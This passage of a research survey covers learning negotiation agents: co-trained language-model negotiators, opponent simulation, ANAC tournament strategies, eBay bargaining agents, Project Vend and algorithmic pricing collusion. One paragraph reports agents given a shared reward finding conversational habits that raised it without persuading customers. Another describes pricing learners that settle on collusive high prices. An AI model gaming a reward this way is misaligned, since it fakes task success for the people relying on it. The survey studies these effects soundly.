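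In the demand game, an agent that trains against an opponent with low demands should learn to make high ones. That is the best reply to its opponent, but two copies of the agent will never agree. Low agreement with a copy may therefore show only that an agent has learned to make high demands. For comparison, two untrained copies of DeepSeek agreed in 75.3% of games, not far above the co-learners' 71%.

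The co-learners also scored about 26 points lower with a copy than with their training partner, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conventions that only the training pair shared. One such convention seems to be an unequal division. In their deals with each other, the second agent received 81% of the value it placed on the whole collection, while the first received 56%. Both agents played each seat equally often, so moving first does not explain the difference. The demand game's two stable equilibria are unequal in the same way.

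The co-learners did not reach more agreements by giving everything away. If failed games count as 0, they got 56% and 63% of their maximum value against GLM-5.2, compared with 52% for the best agent with a frozen training partner.

The smaller models, with 4 billion weights, were less successful. The two co-learners agreed with each other in only 51.7% of games, a lower rate than either reached with a copy of itself, DeepSeek or GLM-5.2. They still reached more deals with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, which were unfamiliar to them, than agents of the same size that had trained against a frozen partner.

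### What keeps the two learners stable

Wang and colleagues tested the stabilising measures in the car-sales task, in which a salesperson phones a potential customer and tries to get permission to follow up on WeChat, a messaging service. In the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 different customers, and each agent called each customer three times. The IB-RL agent succeeded at least once with 89.6% of customers, compared with 84.6% for the best agent that had trained against a frozen customer. The success rates per call were about 59% and 53%.

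Without the pool of past versions and the staggered updates, the salesperson's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds of training. The salesperson's messages had become repetitive templates, and Wang and colleagues stopped the run at round 39 of a planned 90. With both measures, the reward dipped when the customer became harder to persuade and later rose above its starting level.

The comparison shows that the two measures together prevented a collapse in this task. Wang and colleagues removed both at once because separate tests would have taken too much computing time, so either one might have been enough. They ran this test only in car sales, where the customer model was rewarded for behaving realistically. Two negotiators who each want a larger share might need more or less protection against collapse.

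Giving the agents separate rewards also mattered. When both received the same combined reward, the share of customers won over at least once fell from 89.6% to 38.0%. The pair had found conversational habits that raised the shared reward without persuading customers. Convergence is easier to prove when learners have identical interests, but they converge toward behavior that earns a high reward, whether or not it achieves the intended goal.

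Training against several frozen opponents did not substitute for training against a learning one. An agent trained against three different frozen models won over 64.2% of customers, fewer than agents of the same size that had trained against one.

### Simulating the opponent

Retraining is too slow for an agent that has to adjust to a new opponent within a few negotiations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, leave the weights unchanged and spend more computation on each message instead:

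1. A language model reads the transcripts of past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent thinks of five strategies and writes a message for each.
3. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one that leads to the highest reward.

The method imitates smooth fictitious play, a version of fictitious play with slightly randomized best replies. In a game with a short list of actions, smooth fictitious play is a no-regret algorithm. The language version only approximates the opponent's average behavior and the best reply, so the no-regret guarantee doesn't apply to it.

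Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that prediction errors add up at most linearly over the remaining turns. If the simulated opponent's probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points in each of five remaining turns, the predicted reward is off by at most a quarter of its full range.

Such errors are likely against a learning opponent, because an average of its past behavior lags behind its current behavior, as it did for the Q-learners in the demand game. A language model might detect a change sooner, but nobody has proved that it will.

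In the experiments, both sides could read transcripts of all their earlier negotiations. Ordinary language models made little use of them. Over 20 negotiations between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one side's average reward was usually about the same in the last five as in the first five. Agents that simulated their opponent improved with experience, including against three other methods designed for adaptation. In a resource-exchange game, the two sides' total gain was highest when both used simulation.

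That last result is encouraging for co-learning, since two agents that adapted to each other found better trades than two that did not. But the result covers a limited number of negotiations, and a larger total gain doesn't show that the agents' behavior had settled.

### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

The experiments differ in who learns and in what the tests measure:

| Experiment | Who learns | Main measures |
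|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | One side | Score, agreement, transfer to people |
| Liao and colleagues | Both copies, after each batch | Score, agreement, transfer to people and GPT-4 |
| Bakhtin and colleagues, 2021 | All copies | Score, transfer, gain from exploiting the agent (two-player game only) |
| Bergemann and colleagues | One side | Share of the gain, deal rate, transfer |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | One side | Share of the gain, deal rate, transfer |
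| Tabacof and Joglekar | One side | Seller's score, transfer |
| Wang and colleagues | Both sides | Agreement, own value, transfer |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | No retraining, but both sides see past games | Reward over repeated games, total gain |

Only the two-player Diplomacy experiment measured how far an agent was from equilibrium, and its result is a lower bound. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained an exploiter against DORA with a standard learning method, and it won 77.0% of its games. An exploiter trained with their stronger method won 90.5%. A better exploiter might win more, so failing to exploit an agent is weak evidence that the agent is near equilibrium.

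In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language-model agents against a simulated negotiator whose private limit, urgency and rules of behavior they knew. They could therefore calculate the best possible policy against it and measure exactly how far each agent's payoff fell short. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible but differed widely in how much they gained from it. An agent with no shortfall would be playing a best reply to the simulated negotiator, but a Nash equilibrium also requires the simulated negotiator to be playing a best reply to the agent, which it was not designed to do.

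Wang and colleagues did not report testing for equilibrium by freezing one co-learner and training the other further. The 97.4% agreement rate can't replace that test, because two players who are always soft in the demand game also agree every time without being in equilibrium.

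## Tournaments and market data

Agents that have negotiated only with their training partners may share a convention with them that fails with other agents. Tournaments can expose this, because every entrant negotiates with agents that other people designed. Market data come closer to real use, but researchers can rarely tell which algorithm produced a price or an offer.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

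Research teams have entered programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. In its main league, two programs take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's valuations. *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition. Each pair had 60 seconds to agree on 4 to 10 issues, with 200 to 10,000 possible deals. A program's score was its own valuation of the deal, from 0 to 1, or 0 if the talks failed. The organisers ranked programs by their own average score and, separately, by the two sides' combined score.

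In most earlier editions, agents began each negotiation with no memory of previous ones. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) lists the exceptions up to 2022, and *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (ANAC, 2026) gives the latest rule.

| Edition | What agents could carry over between negotiations |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Stored data, but opponents were anonymous |
| 2017, 2018 | Experience of the same negotiation with the same opponents, repeated six times |
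| 2021 | Stored data, which agents could learn from only in separate phases |
| 2022 | Any files, with opponents' names |
| 2026 | Nothing |

The 2021 rules were complicated, and only two of the eight entrants learned between negotiations. In 2022, each pair negotiated 50 times over new, randomly generated issues, and 11 of the 19 agents used what they had stored from earlier negotiations.

### How entrants handled opponents that learn

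The strategies described below react to an opponent's earlier behavior, and none predicts how the opponent will learn. ChargingBoul, which came second in 2022, looks only at the previous meeting. It splits the opponent's past offers into an earlier and a later half (Shymanski 2025, *ChargingBoul*). If the later half contains more distinct offers, it adds 1 to a count n, splits that half again and repeats the comparison. A high n means the opponent started making new offers very late.

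If n is at least 5, ChargingBoul delays its own concessions to match. After a fraction t of the time has passed, it aims for a deal worth about

0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − t^(1/E)), where E = 0.2 · 2^(5−n).

With 10% of the time left, the agent aims for 0.70 if n was 5 and 0.94 if n was 7. This works if the opponent behaves as it did last time. If the opponent is also copying, each agent matches a strategy that the other may have just dropped, as happens when players in the demand game revise simultaneously.

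Tjaronchery10Agent starts by refusing to concede, which is meant to teach the opponent to give way. Its designer, Amsalem, had it soften after three failed negotiations in a row. MiCROAgent doesn't learn. It ranks the deals from best to worst for itself and moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer, so an opponent can't train it to concede by being stubborn.

Ebrahimnezhad and Nassiri-Mofakham (2022) call their agent, LuckyAgent2022, a "stop-learning multi-armed bandit". A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and this one stops learning at a chosen point. After that, its opponent no longer has to adapt to changes in what LuckyAgent2022 has learned, but LuckyAgent2022 can't respond if the opponent changes. A bug in its learning mechanism left it last in the official tournament, with an average score of 0.301. With the bug fixed,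 it came second in Renting's rerun, with 0.724.

### What learning was worth

Renting also ran the tournament with every agent's memory erased after each negotiation. The table gives some of the ranks by own score.

| Agent | Rank with memory erased | Rank with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 4 | 2 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 17 | 3 |
| LearningAgent | 18 | 7 |
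| AgentFO2 | 5 | 9 |
| SmartAgent | 8 | 19 |

DreamTeam109Agent, which gained the most, accepts a wider range of deals from an opponent after scoring badly against it. SmartAgent would have done better without its memory in this comparison. But the experiment switched off every agent's learning at once, so its results mix the benefit of an agent's own learning with the effect of facing opponents that learn. Erasing one agent's memory while the others kept theirs would have separated the two.

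Renting extended the tournament from 50 meetings per pair to 1,000 to see whether the scores would settle. The averages moved noticeably until about round 400 and were fairly stable after that, though small movements still changed the ranking. AgentFO2 got worse over the rounds. The agents without a learning mechanism had steadier scores. These scores are averages over 100 rounds and many opponents, so they don't show whether the strategies settled.

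The rankings also depend on which other agents enter. Renting worked out the results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more entrants. Every agent won in at least one group, and ChargingBoul, the winner of the full rerun, won in about a third of them.

An agent's average score against all entrants is a useful guide only if people would keep using the losing agents. *Renting* therefore treated the choice of agent as a game in which two owners each pick one entrant to negotiate for them. A naive strategy that never learns formed an equilibrium in this game, even though most of the top-ranked agents in the tournament did learn. The equilibrium holds only among the submitted agents, so an owner could still do better with a newly designed one.

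### Reinforcement learning in the competition

Most ANAC agents, including the winners, were rule-based as of 2024, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). In the 2025 main league, one agent bargained with several others in turn, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals. One of the top three entries used reinforcement learning. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAC Agent and RUFL tied for first place at 0.399 each. SAC Agent used Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to decide how fast to concede, while RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals. In the supply-chain league, where agents run simulated factories, the winners relied on rules designed for that market for the second year running.

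The 2026 league ended in August. It rewarded agents both for the deal they reached and for guessing the opponent's preferences better than the opponent guessed theirs. Each guess gets an accuracy between 0 and 1, and the two agents split one extra point in proportion. If A's accuracy is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4. An agent therefore gains by making offers that mislead anyone trying to learn from them. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists the season's final scores but not the agents' methods, so it can't be used to update the count of reinforcement learners.

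Tests outside the competition gave mixed results for reinforcement learning. The agent in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) outscored seven former ANAC winners, the best of them by 25%. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) describes an agent that did well against opponents and on problems it hadn't trained on. But the reinforcement learner that Renting, Moerland and colleagues built in 2024 struggled against many of the 2022 entrants. ChargingBoul averaged about 0.96 out of 1 against it, according to Shymanski.

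### Bargaining agents trained on eBay data

In eBay's Best Offer listings, a seller posts a price and buyers can propose a lower one, and each side can make at most three offers. Backus, Blake, Larsen and a co-author released data on more than 88 million such listings, over 25 million of them with back-and-forth bargaining. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) first used these data to train a neural network to imitate people on eBay, including when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers reply. They then trained a buyer agent and a seller agent against that network.

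The imitation network stays fixed while an agent trains against it, so the agent faces a single-learner problem. Green and Plunkett chose this approach because self-play isn't enough for bargaining, which isn't zero-sum.

The seller agent sold more often and at higher prices than human sellers, and the buyer agent bought more often and at lower prices than human buyers. According to the abstract of *The Science of the Deal* (2022), the buyer agent opens lower than human buyers and bargains longer. The seller agent refuses most first offers, especially generous ones, because a buyer who opens high is probably willing to pay more. Human buyers often respond to a refusal by paying the full list price.

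These gains depend on how closely the network imitates people. The data show whether an offer came with a message but not what the message said. They also contain no offers of $0, so the network had no way to learn how people would react to one. Green and Plunkett dealt with the second problem by allowing only offers that were common in the data.

An agent can reasonably treat the other side as fixed if it is one among millions of traders who rarely meet it twice, and if people keep bargaining as they did in the data. Suppose a seller lists an item at 100, values keeping it at 60, and receives an offer of 90. Accepting gains 30. If 80% of buyers would respond to a refusal by paying 100 and the rest would leave, refusing gains 32 on average. But if many sellers refused such offers, buyers might learn to open lower or shop elsewhere. If only 70% then paid the list price, refusing would gain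 28, and accepting would be better.

Widespread use by buyers would cause a similar problem. If most buyers' agents opened with low offers regardless of what they were willing to pay, sellers would learn less from a low offer and might raise their list prices or stop making counter-offers. Companies that retrained their agents on the new data would then be adapting to each other. Green and Plunkett expect reinforcement learners to make many economic decisions in the near future, which would undermine the assumption behind their own training method.

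### Trials with people

In a 2025 ANAC pilot, conference participants negotiated with autonomous agents 1,456 times, over trade deals, survival tools and groceries. The organisers reported that two participants won prizes, but not what deals the participants and agents reached.

Anthropic's Project Vend, also in 2025, used real money. A version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It announced an end to the discounts but offered them again within days, and the shop lost money. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, went much better. In the first phase, customers could learn from each other what worked while the model's weights stayed the same, so the trial shows people adapting to an agent rather than two learning algorithms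 adapting to each other.

### Pricing algorithms

The best-known field evidence on algorithms that may be adapting to each other comes from pricing. Competing sellers play a repeated general-sum game in which each seller's best price depends on the other's. Pricing differs from negotiation because sellers post prices to customers and make no offers to each other.

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated such a game in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their main setting, two Q-learners repeatedly chose one of 15 prices, and each remembered both prices from the previous round. No theorem guaranteed that they would converge, but in more than 99% of runs, both policies eventually stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. The learners typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. If one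 learner cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds, and then both returned to high prices.

The learners took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. The learners also explored less and less, so by the end little could change their policies. Calvano and colleagues checked whether the final policies were best replies to each other and found that many pairs were only close to an equilibrium.

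Other economists found that the high prices depended on how the sellers learned and which rivals they faced. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) let each seller also update the values of prices it had not charged, by calculating what each price would have earned. Prices then fell close to the competitive level. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired sellers with rivals they had not trained against, and the high prices broke down, as private conventions between negotiators can.

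Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for similar effects at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (working paper 2020, revised and published 2024). Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. They inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the study relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which an individual station doesn't control.

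In the working paper, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted but rose by about 28% if both did, starting about a year after both had adopted.

The delay is consistent with algorithms slowly learning to keep prices high, since a fixed rule should have taken effect sooner. But the owners could also have spent that year adjusting the settings. Brown and MacKay (2023) also showed that sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without learning, by using fixed rules, if some of them react faster than others.

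Stable prices at the petrol stations would not prove that the algorithms had reached an equilibrium, because learners that have stopped exploring can also settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know how a rival's software would respond to prices the station has never charged. Calvano and colleagues could test this because they had both programs, but researchers studying a real market usually have only the prices.
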